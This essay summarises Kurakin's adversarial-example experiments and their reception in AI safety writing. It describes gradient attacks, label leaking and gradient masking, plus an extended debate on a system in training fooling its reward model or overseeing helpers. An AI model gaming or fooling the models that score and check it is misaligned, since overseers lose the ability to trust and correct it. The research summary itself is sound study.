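# Alexey Kurakin's adversarial-example research in AI safety writing

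## What Kurakin's two experiments of 2016 measured

Alexey Kurakin researches the security and privacy of machine learning. IEEE's *Alexey Kurakin* (2023), a conference speaker page, lists him as a staff research engineer on Google Brain's Privacy & Security team, with a doctorate in computer science from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology.

Kurakin wrote two papers with Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio in 2016 about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets them wrong. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* tested whether adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed on paper and photographed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* tested whether a large classifier would learn to resist adversarial examples if it was trained on them. Both papers appeared in 2017 at ICLR,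 a leading machine learning conference. According to Kurakin's publication list at Google Research, the first was in a workshop and the second was in the main programme.

### Why tiny changes fool an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The list for ImageNet, the collection of photographs Kurakin used, has 1,000 labels, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. Researchers therefore measure accuracy in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier ranks the correct label first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct label among the first five. Accuracy below means top-1 accuracy unless stated otherwise.

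Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, written J(X, y), a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label y of the image X. The training program calculates the gradient of this loss, which lists how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each of the network's parameters, and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

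Each change can be tiny because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the input has n values, the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The attacker can shift the total by εmn by moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign. This shift grows with the number of values, even if ε stays the same. Inception v3, the Google classifier studied in both Kurakin papers, takes in about 268,000 values per picture, so even an invisible ε can add up to a large shift. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. Their attack made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, though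 with a large ε of a quarter of the full pixel range.

### Three methods of attack

Kurakin's papers give ε on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. With ε = 16, each pixel value can change by at most 16, about 6% of the range. "Adversarial examples in the physical world" compares three methods within that limit.

The fast method (in full, the fast gradient sign method) comes from Goodfellow and colleagues and needs a single gradient calculation:

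X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, y))

Here X′ is the altered image and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

X₀ = X,  Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)))

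The step size α was 1. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and his co-authors set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, both of which equal 20 at ε = 16.

The least-likely-class method is also iterative, but it does without the true label. The attacker looks up the label t that the network rates least probable for the clean picture, and steps towards it:

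X₀ = X,  Xₙ₊₁ = Clip(Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, t)))

The minus sign means that each step lowers the loss for t, which makes the network more confident in that wrong label. On ImageNet, an attack that only raises the loss for the correct label may just change the prediction from one dog breed to another, whereas the least likely label is usually unrelated to the picture.

### From file to paper to phone camera

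Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio took their pictures from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 images that the network had not seen in training. They laid out clean and altered versions of each picture in pairs, with QR codes as markers, and printed the pages on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. A program used the markers to cut out each picture, and Inception v3 classified the cut-outs.

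For every combination of method and ε, they ran the test twice, each time on 102 images. In the random case, they picked images at random to estimate how often an attack would succeed on a picture the attacker didn't choose. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the network classified correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered, and for which it gave its top prediction a probability of at least 0.8. This case represents an attacker who can choose the picture and check beforehand that the digital attack works.

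Plain accuracy on the photographs mixes two things, the attack and the damage that printing does to any picture. So the three also defined a destruction rate. Take the images that the network gets right when clean and wrong when altered, since those are the attacks that worked on file. The destruction rate is the share of them that the network gets right again from the photograph:

destruction rate = (clean right, altered wrong, photo of altered right) ÷ (clean right, altered wrong)

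At ε = 16 the results were as follows. The three accuracy columns are for random images.

| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Attacks destroyed, random | Attacks destroyed, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
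| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reverses the ranking of the three methods. The least-likely-class method is highly effective on digital files, where the fast method is the crudest of the three, but the fast method is easily the most effective on photographed prints. The classifier's accuracy on the fast method's images is almost the same before and after photography (36.3% and 36.4%), but the 12.5% destruction rate shows that photography did change some results: about half a dozen images were classified correctly again, and a similar number were misclassified for the first time.

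Kurakin and his co-authors attribute the reversal to the subtlety of the iterative perturbations. The fast method changes every pixel value by the full ε, producing a coarse, strong pattern that can lose some of its strength and still work. An iterative attack makes a finer pattern, does not always use the full ε, and bases each step on the exact pixel values left by the previous one, which printing and photographing change. The prefiltered results surprised the researchers but fit this explanation. Hand-picked, high-confidence attacks survived better than random ones with the fast method, as one would expect, but worse with both iterative methods at ε = 16. The researchers think an iterative attack reaches very high confidence through delicate adjustments of pixels to one another, which the camera then destroys.

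A further experiment broke the camera's effect on images into simpler operations and tested each one. On 1,000 images at ε = 16, changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. This would be expected if the iterative attacks depend on fine detail.

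Small differences in these numbers deserve little weight, because each condition used its own 102 images, and accuracy on photographs of clean prints ranged from 63.7% to 79.8% across the twelve random-case conditions. The gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is far too wide for that variation to explain. The size of the perturbation also mattered. At ε = 2, photography destroyed 61.1% of the fast attacks on random images. For the fast method at ε = 16, "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" concludes that an attacker could expect about two thirds of the photographs to fool the network's first guess and about a third to fool all five of its guesses. But the network also got a fifth of the clean photographs wrong, so the attack may not account for all of the two thirds.

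### How far the photo result reaches

These tests were white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker had the network's architecture and all its parameters, which the gradient calculation requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and has to build the adversarial example on another model, hoping that it will transfer, or fool the target as well. The photo paper offers only a demonstration of the black-box case, without a success rate. Kurakin and his co-authors held several prints up to the TensorFlow camera demo, an open-source phone app that ran a different model, and saw the label change from right to wrong. They repeated this live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking event.

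The prints were also flat, and the camera faced them. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the printed examples seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues cited earlier findings that attacks made by standard methods often fail after minor changes of viewpoint. To address this, they chose a pattern that works on average over many random rotations, distances and lighting conditions. With this method they made a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied angles. The limit therefore came from the 2016 methods rather than from physical attacks in general, and Kurakin's paper had suggested that modelling the physical transformation would give stronger attacks.

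However, an attack that works on one kind of vision system can fail on another. In *Three Paper Thursday*, Shepherd describes how one team's stop-sign posters fooled two purpose-trained sign classifiers every time. A second team then ran images of the altered signs through two standard object detectors, and the attack never succeeded.

### Training ImageNet classifiers to resist

Adversarial training means training a model on correctly labeled adversarial examples that are generated as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it on handwritten digits, where it cut the error rate under the fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio wanted to know whether the method would scale to ImageNet, a much harder problem involving a much larger network.

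They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images. In each batch they replaced 16 images with altered versions, made from the network as it stood at that moment, so that the attack kept pace with the defence. For speed they used a one-step attack, the single-step form of the least-likely-class method: X′ = X − ε · sign(∇J(X, t)). The loss for a batch was a weighted average:

loss = (sum of J over clean images + λ × sum of J over altered images) ÷ ((m − k) + λk)

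where m is the batch size, k the number of altered images and λ their relative weight. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the altered half of the batch carries a little under a quarter of the total weight. The three drew ε at random for each image, between 0 and 16 with small values more likely, because a network that trains at one fixed ε learns to resist only changes of that size.

The network was 73.9% accurate at ε = 16 against the attack it had trained on, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3. Its accuracy on clean images was 0.8 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's (77.6% instead of 78.4%). Changing the proportion of clean images in the training batches shifted this balance only slightly. Removing them entirely lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by less than half a point. Training on random noise instead of adversarial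 examples gave no protection, so disturbing the pixels was not enough by itself.

The team then attacked the same kind of network with the iterative least-likely-class method, and accuracy fell to about 30% even at ε = 2 and to 1.5% at ε = 16. The 73.9% therefore measures resistance only to attacks that calculate a single gradient. The model wasn't secure against every one-step attack either. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) called the robustness misleading after a small random step before the gradient calculation raised the model's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

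Kurakin and his co-authors tried the obvious remedy, training on iterative attacks, but it did not help. It also takes a lot of computation, because each step of the attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the remedy work on small datasets with larger networks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which Kurakin co-wrote, applied it to ImageNet using 53 machines.

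### When attacked images score better than clean ones

In the training paper, when the team used the ordinary fast method for both training and testing, the network surprisingly scored higher on attacked images (87.0% at ε = 16) than on clean images (76.6%).

Kurakin and his co-authors called this label leaking. The fast method uses a simple, fixed rule to compute its pattern from the true label y. The pattern therefore contains information about the label, and a network trained on thousands of such patterns can learn to identify the label from them. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the restricted set of examples that the fast method can produce. Researchers had not noticed the effect in earlier work on handwritten digits because the error rate in that work stayed higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

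To prevent label leaking, the main experiments kept the true label out of the attack and stepped towards the least likely class instead. With that method for both training and testing, the network scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones, so the attacked score was lower, as expected. The method may not prevent label leaking completely. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) reported it even in networks whose training attacks had not used the true label. Because of label leaking, a defence's very high score under attack can mean that the attack is broken.

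### Bigger models, and attacks that do not travel

To test the effect of size, Kurakin and his co-authors varied the number of filters in each layer of Inception v3 from half the usual number to double. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means the attack did not reduce accuracy. Without adversarial training, robustness was highest at one size and lower in networks that were larger or smaller. With adversarial training, robustness to one-step attacks kept rising with size and came close to 1 at double width. Robustness to iterative attacks mostly rose with size, but no network came near 1. The team could not train networks large enough to find out where the gains would stop.

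"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reported that adversarial training gave little protection against iterative attacks, but also that these attacks transferred poorly between networks. Kurakin and his coauthors took four ordinary networks (two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting points, a variant of it, and the newer Inception v4), made attacks on one at ε = 16, kept those that fooled it, and tried them on the others. Attacks made with the one-step fast method transferred in 47% to 59% of cases, basic iterative attacks in 30% to 46%, and iterative least-likely-class attacks in only 9% to 15%. The attacks that worked best on their own network transferred least often. The researchers suggested that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of the network they attack, but did not study this further. They concluded that a black-box attacker would do best with one-step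 attacks, and that because adversarial training resists these, the trained network had some indirect protection.

All four networks in that comparison had ordinary training. Na and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, using networks that had been through Kurakin's adversarial training. A defended network kept 55.8% accuracy against iterative attacks made on an undefended network, but only 28.5% against attacks made on another defended network. An attacker who trains a substitute network the same way can therefore regain much of the effectiveness that the defense was meant to remove.

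## Where AI safety writers cited the work, and where they did not

Kurakin's experiments dealt with photographs and labels. Within a year, others were citing them in discussions of whether advanced AI would do what its designers intend, though less often than one might expect. The best-known research agenda of the period does not cite him.

### The missing citation in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

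Dario Amodei and colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016 to turn general worries about AI into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) found that Amodei's paper was the second most cited work in a group of 1,268 publications on AI risk and the future of AI. The paper discusses adversarial examples and thanks the Google Brain team, so readers could easily assume that it drew on Kurakin's work.

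*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* first appeared on 21 June 2016 and could hardly have cited *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which Kurakin and his co-authors posted on 8 July. Amodei and colleagues could have added a citation when they revised their paper on 25 July, but their reference list has no entry for Kurakin. His paper on adversarial training did not come out until that autumn.

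Amodei and colleagues write about accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They discuss adversarial examples under reward hacking, one of their five problems, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. One of their illustrations is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.

Amodei and colleagues listed six causes of reward hacking, one of which concerns abstract goals. A designer cannot easily write a formula for an abstract idea, so a neural network may have to learn it from examples, and neural networks can be vulnerable to what they called "adversarial counterexamples". A reward model is a network that scores another system's behaviour. If it gives an absurdly high score to some odd combination of inputs, a system being trained to maximise the score may find that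 combination and keep producing it.

In this scenario, the system's own training finds the reward model's mistakes without any attacker, whereas in Kurakin's experiments a person calculated a gradient to fool a classifier. When describing the scenario, Amodei and colleagues cited the 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and others that found adversarial examples in neural networks, and the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that introduced the fast method.

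"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketches ten remedies for reward hacking. One is to make learned components resist counterexamples, for instance through adversarial training, but according to the paper, this could address only part of the problem. It would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes, for example, because even a perfectly robust mess detector would find no mess in a black image.

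"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes attacks by outsiders, Kurakin's subject, in a list of neighbouring fields near its end, along with privacy, fairness and policy. The security entry consists of a single question, about what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, and six references, including a paper on black-box attacks that Goodfellow co-wrote. Kurakin's "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" would probably have been cited there too if it had come out a month earlier. The paper is connected to Kurakin's line of work through his co-author Goodfellow, whom Amodei and colleagues also thanked for helpful discussions.

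### OpenAI's "traction on AI safety"

Goodfellow was working at OpenAI when he and Kurakin wrote the training paper. He is also the first of six authors listed on OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (February 2017). The post, written for a general technical audience, did use Kurakin's photographs to make a point about AI safety. It includes a photograph of a printed picture of a washing machine, which a classifier labels "safe", as in a strongbox.

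The six authors called the approach "quite robust" and gave no success rates. That description fits the fast method but not the least-likely-class method, because most of the latter's attacks failed once the images were photographed.

They argued briefly that adversarial examples give "some traction on AI safety". People who think about AI safety, they wrote, usually have the hardest problems in mind, such as how to make agents far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intended. But adversarial examples already make simple existing algorithms behave in ways nobody intended, and researchers can work on that problem in the short term.

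The post also makes this point about agents, not only classifiers. It cites new work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In that work, changes to the screen too faint for a person to notice could make an agent playing Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved up.

Almost any adversarial example would support this argument, and the post starts with an older one, a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. The photographs from Kurakin's experiment also show that an attacker can cause the failure without being able to alter the image file that the classifier receives.

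The post is much more pessimistic about defences than Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were a few months earlier. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had described adversarial training as the most secure defence known. In the post, Goodfellow and his OpenAI co-authors reported that adversarial training works partly by accident, through gradient masking, which hides the gradient an attacker would use.

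They explained the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 99.9% probability of being an aeroplane and a 0.1% probability of being a cat. A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, so an attacker can work out which changes favour "cat". Now suppose the owner makes the classifier output only the most likely label, "aeroplane". Tiny changes no longer affect the output, so the attacker can't tell which ones favour "cat". But the classifier still mistakes the same pictures for cats.

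The attacker can also recover the lost information by recording the classifier's outputs for a set of inputs and training a substitute model to match them. The substitute has a usable gradient, and adversarial examples made using it very often fool the original classifier too.

OpenAI's evidence that adversarial training masks gradients was that adversarial examples made on another model often fooled the trained model even when a direct attack on it failed. If training had mainly corrected the model's mistakes, both kinds of attack should have become harder. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on an earlier network's output probabilities instead of on plain labels, showed the same pattern.

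This fits poorly with Kurakin and his colleagues' hope that weak transfer would give trained networks some indirect protection, though the post has no figures to compare with theirs. Later in 2017, Kurakin's own work with Tramèr on attacks that begin with a small random step provided evidence for the more pessimistic view.

### A conference report for the Future of Life Institute

Both of Kurakin's papers reached readers concerned with AI risk in May 2017, through Viktoriya Krakovna's post about that spring's ICLR conference. Krakovna is an AI safety researcher who had given Amodei and colleagues feedback on their paper. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, republished her post.

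Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, reported that adversarial images now worked after being printed and photographed. She mentioned this alongside another team's attack on image segmentation, in which a network marks out the objects in a scene, and found the implications for self-driving cars disturbing. An attacker might, for example, stop a car from recognising pedestrians. Kurakin's own test was much milder and used a phone pointed straight at a sheet of paper.

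Among the defences, Krakovna noted progress in scaling adversarial training to larger models and datasets, and the finding that higher-capacity models were more resistant. But Kurakin's results showed a steady gain from size only in adversarially trained networks. Krakovna thought that attacks were still ahead overall but that defences were starting to catch up.

She did not connect any of this to the goals of AI systems. Her post is about security, as its title indicates, and its main connection to AI risk is the organisation that republished it. Neither she nor the OpenAI authors named Kurakin in their text.

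### A reprint among essays on superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who runs the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville, gave the photo paper a much more prominent place. He reprinted it as chapter 8 of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), a 28-chapter anthology he edited. It appears in the opening part, "Concerns of Luminaries", alongside Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" and work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The chapter before it is Nate Soares's "The Value Learning Problem", on how a machine might learn what people value. The photo paper is the only one of the part's eleven chapters that reports experiments.

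The publisher describes *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* as a book on the "AI control problem", or how to keep advanced AI under human control. A test of whether printed photographs fool a classifier is an odd fit for that description. The editor's view of how the two fields in his title are related may partly explain why it was included.

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, argued that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to make sure that none gets past its safety mechanisms. He thought this standard was unreachable because every security system eventually fails. He rated failures of narrow systems, such as image classifiers, as no more serious than ordinary security failures, but thought a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.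 Someone who holds this view has a reason to include successful attacks on present-day systems in a book about control. J. Beidler, in a review quoted by the publisher, describes the anthology's preface as a history of AI's failures and of how people might have prevented them.

Reviewers paid little attention to Kurakin's chapter. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who had also written a chapter for the book, praised the collection in a blog post, *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018). He called most of the eleven reprints modern classics and discussed seven of them by name, but not Kurakin's.

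Häggström referred readers who wanted a more systematic account to Michaël Trazzi's review on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Trazzi covered every chapter. He liked Kurakin's for its concrete experiments and pictures, and wrote that it made him think about security more pragmatically. His example, noise on a stop sign, is closer to later work by other teams than to Kurakin's printed pages.

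Trazzi also saw a connection to chapter 17, "Adversarial Machine Learning", which Phillip Kuznetsov and six co-authors wrote for the book. They classified attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model and warned that an attacker with enough time and effort can build a stand-in model and cause harm. Trazzi read both chapters as being about security, in a book largely about superintelligence.

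### Two literatures that mostly cite themselves

A few posts and a reprint cannot show how the wider field used this kind of work. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya studied the larger pattern for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters by citation links. They searched the map for keywords in three areas of AI safety, then read titles and abstracts to discard clusters that were mostly about something else. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total.

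The largest of the eight, with 4,406 papers (29% of the total), consisted almost entirely of work on making and resisting adversarial examples. The area had hardly any papers before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017, the year Kurakin presented both of his papers at ICLR. The timing is weak evidence of his influence, because machine learning as a whole was growing fast. In discussing this area, Toner and Acharya described only its two most cited papers, Szegedy's from 2013 and Goodfellow's from 2014. Amodei and colleagues had cited the same two on adversarial counterexamples.

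Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. But their search method probably exaggerates the imbalance, because it would find a lot of work on attacks and miss some of the work on ordinary failures. Their keywords for robustness included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", but not "distributional shift", the term for a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. They left that term out because it is common across many areas of machine learning.

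"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was in a ninth, mixed cluster that also contained Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and not in any of the other eight. Because the clusters are based on citations, this suggests that researchers on adversarial examples and writers on AI risk mostly cited work from their own group. The separation is not complete, because the ninth cluster also included some technical safety research.

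The definition of safety had widened in the meantime. Amodei and colleagues had counted distributional shift and unsafe exploration (a system doing harm while it tries things out) as safety problems, but had left deliberate attacks to the field of security. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind grouped all three under robustness, which it treated as one part of AI safety, and Toner and Acharya drew on that scheme for their own categories. Adversarial examples were also the main subject of CSET's 2021 introduction to robustness, in the series Key Concepts in AI Safety. Under the wider definition, Kurakin's experiments count as safety research.

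### Kurakin's own reasons

Kurakin and his two co-authors described both projects as security research. In the abstract of *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they wrote about security concerns, an adversary and a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker can do. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker could feed data directly into the classifier. The three pointed out that this does not hold for a system that takes its input from a camera, and they ran the printing experiment to test whether such a system was still vulnerable.

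In the training paper they again reasoned from the attacker's interests. For instance, they found that adversarial examples transferred between networks more often when ε was larger, and concluded that a black-box attacker has an incentive to change the image more.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training when security against adversarial examples is a concern and, even without an attacker, when a model is overfitting, meaning it has learned peculiarities of its training data that do not carry over to new data. In earlier work on small datasets, adversarial training had reduced errors on ordinary test images, but on ImageNet it slightly increased them. They suggested this may be because large ImageNet models still make many mistakes on their own training images, so overfitting is not their main problem and an extra constraint can lower accuracy overall.

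Neither recommendation concerns a system that pursues the wrong goal. Goodfellow and his OpenAI co-authors linked fooled classifiers to the question of whether machines will do what their designers intend, in a post that Kurakin did not co-write.

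## The arguments over whether adversarial robustness is an alignment problem

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Three different claims connect adversarial examples to it, and discussions often run them together:

- Outsiders can attack a system that is already in use.
- A system in training can exploit the errors of the model that scores it.
- The existence of adversarial examples shows that models have not learned human concepts.

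Kurakin's results bear directly on the claim about outsiders. Neither of his papers includes a second system that learns from the classifier's scores. An iterative attack resembles that kind of learning because both search for inputs that a network misjudges. But Kurakin's attacks used the network's exact gradient and stayed within ε of a real photograph, whereas a language model in training usually gets only a score for each output and can produce text that is far from normal. On the question of human concepts, Kurakin measured how often labels changed, and a changed label is consistent with several accounts of what the network had learned.

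### Whether outsiders would bother with tiny changes

Some security researchers doubt that experiments like Kurakin's are very informative about real attacks. Justin Gilmer and four co-authors, including Ian Goodfellow, argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that work on tiny perturbations does not match real security threats. Attackers rarely need to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

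Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, also wanted researchers to look beyond small perturbations. They pointed out that malware only has to get past the detector and doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless program. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture or distort it in a new way. Defenders also have options that the standard tests leave out, such as checking the images from a car's several cameras against one another.

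*Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023) raises a broader doubt. It compares the field to code-breaking research in the 1990s and argues that complex mathematical attacks make good academic papers, but most attackers will probably get in through insecure software.

These objections count more against Kurakin's defence than against his attacks. A classifier that fails when the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 16 also fails when the attacker can do more. But an adversarially trained network's score within that limit does not show how it would handle a rotated image or a half-covered sign.

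### FAR.AI's argument about helper models

The fullest case for treating robustness as an alignment problem is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which Adam Gleave wrote for FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. It is mainly about systems in training and only secondarily about outside attackers.

Its starting premise is that most plans for aligning an AI system rely on other AI systems. Gleave calls the system that acts in the world the main system, and those that help to train or check it helpers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, the helper is a reward model. People judge a sample of the main system's outputs, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the main system is trained to get high scores from the reward model. Proposals for scalable oversight, which aim to supervise work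 too complex for people to judge unaided, also depend on helpers.

The next premise is that training sets the main system against its helper, because it reinforces whatever the helper scores highly, even when the score is a mistake. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had raised the same worry about learned reward functions.

A toy calculation, with invented figures, shows why a low error rate may not help much. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives top marks to 1 output in 1,000, ranking it above every good one. A developer generates n independent outputs and keeps the one with the best score. The developer ends up with an error whenever the batch contains at least one:

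chance of selecting an error = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Outputs generated (n) | Chance that the best-scored one is an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This reward model is right on 99.9% of typical outputs. Cutting its error rate to 1 in 10,000 would only mean that the developer needs ten times as many outputs to reach the same odds. Reinforcement learning may find errors sooner than random sampling would, because it builds on outputs that have already scored well. However, real reward models don't give every error the highest score, and an overrated output may be only a little worse than a good one.

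Gleave rated the risk of several approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. He rated RLHF and scalable oversight as high risk because fooling the helper raises the main system's score. He rated imitation learning, which trains a system to copy human demonstrations, as low to medium risk, but its performance is limited to around the human level. He gave the same rating to tools that only inspect a finished system. Even these tools come under some pressure, because a developer whose expensive system fails an inspection will probably adjust the training and try again until it passes.

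The argument also depends on worst-case errors persisting as AI systems become more capable, and the evidence for this was mixed when Gleave wrote. To his knowledge, no machine learning system for a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack. The best ImageNet defence he cited guaranteed the right label for 77.8% of images against extremely small perturbations, while the best ordinary classifier scored 91.0% on clean images. With perturbations three times as large, still too small for a person to see, the guaranteed figure dropped to 54.6%. He also cited a program that plays Go better than any human but loses to a specially trained opponent. However, he acknowledged that more capable systems are often more robust, and that many of these failures look like incompetence, which truly intelligent systems might outgrow.

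He gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI able to reshape the whole economy), 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. He set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. If the solution comes late, AI helpers will still be vulnerable when developers most need them.

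Gleave thought that robustness research like Kurakin's had already received a lot of attention for modest progress, and he was more excited about alignment methods that still work when the helpers are vulnerable. For instance, developers could use several independent helpers, or let the main system query only the helpers it needs for training. They could also periodically restore an earlier saved version of the main system and retrain it with the updated helper, so that the helper only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same trick.

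One of his examples of a fooled helper came from adversarial training, where the helper is the program that generates attacks and the main system is the network that trains on them. The network can defeat the helper's attacks through gradient masking without becoming robust. The label leaking in Kurakin's training experiment is arguably an even closer match. In both cases a system in training exploits a flaw in its test, though neither involves a reward model or human values.

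### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed the argument in the post's comments. He agreed that AI systems' lack of robustness matters in various ways, but doubted that it causes serious problems for RLHF or similar training schemes.

Greenblatt's main reply was that developers can keep retraining the reward model. When the main system exploits an error in the reward model, people reviewing its outputs see the faulty ones, and their corrections train the reward model to score such outputs lower. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the kind of output the main system is producing at the time. If the reward model is easy to fool, developers need more human judgements, which makes training less efficient, but he thought efficiency was already acceptable and improving as models grew.

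Gleave partly agreed, but thought that the number of judgements could become unmanageable. Suppose, as another toy example, that the reward model overrates 1,000 of a million possible outputs. Ten human corrections would leave about one error if each removed half of those remaining, but fixing them all would take about 1,000 corrections if each removed only the error that someone had just spotted. Gleave saw little reason to expect the easier case, because models had remained vulnerable even after deliberate adversarial training, and RLHF does the same kind of patching only as a side effect.

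Greenblatt also pointed out that developers commonly limit the optimisation by adding a penalty that grows as the main system moves away from its starting model. This restricts how far the system can go to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gleave considered this the best reason to think that RLHF might not need robustness, but he worried about systems that have to do much better than people. A starting model trained on human text might lack the necessary abilities, so developers would have to train it for longer and let it move further. Greenblatt wasn't convinced, because a model that predicts human writers well enough may already have to be smarter than they are.

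Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Greenblatt's example was Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the main system directly on people's choices between outputs. He thought it should remove the concern for basic RLHF. Gleave noted that the method's inventors derive it from the same objective as RLHF, including the penalty. He suspected that the problem was still there implicitly, but said he was far from certain.

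The two also disagreed about how much harm a fooled reward model could do. Greenblatt expected it to make a system less useful rather than dangerous. He thought the failure would show up early and that companies would have a commercial reason to fix it. Gleave feared that even a temporary mistake could reward undesirable behaviour and so build up a part of the system that works against its designers. Further training might remove that part, or might make it harder to detect.

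An example in Gleave's own post favours Greenblatt here, because it shows that a reward model can be easy to fool and still be reliable about the outcomes that matter most. A self-driving car gets 1 point for reaching its destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and minus 10 for crashing. The reward model has an obvious flaw, but the worst result is a delay.

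In a later exchange, Gleave mostly accepted that for ordinary RLHF with regular retraining, the problem is one of efficiency. At worst, he thought, the system would move from one error to another and end up useless. He maintained his argument in the case of scalable oversight, because Greenblatt's reply depends on a person recognising the faulty output, and scalable oversight is meant to handle outputs that people cannot judge. Greenblatt believed that his reasoning covered those schemes too. Gleave thought the best argument for this was that a helper that answers "I don't know" when it is out of its depth would be easier to build than a fully robust one.

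Greenblatt's position is stronger when people can check the work. When they can't, he needs another source of corrections, and the exchange did not settle what that would be.

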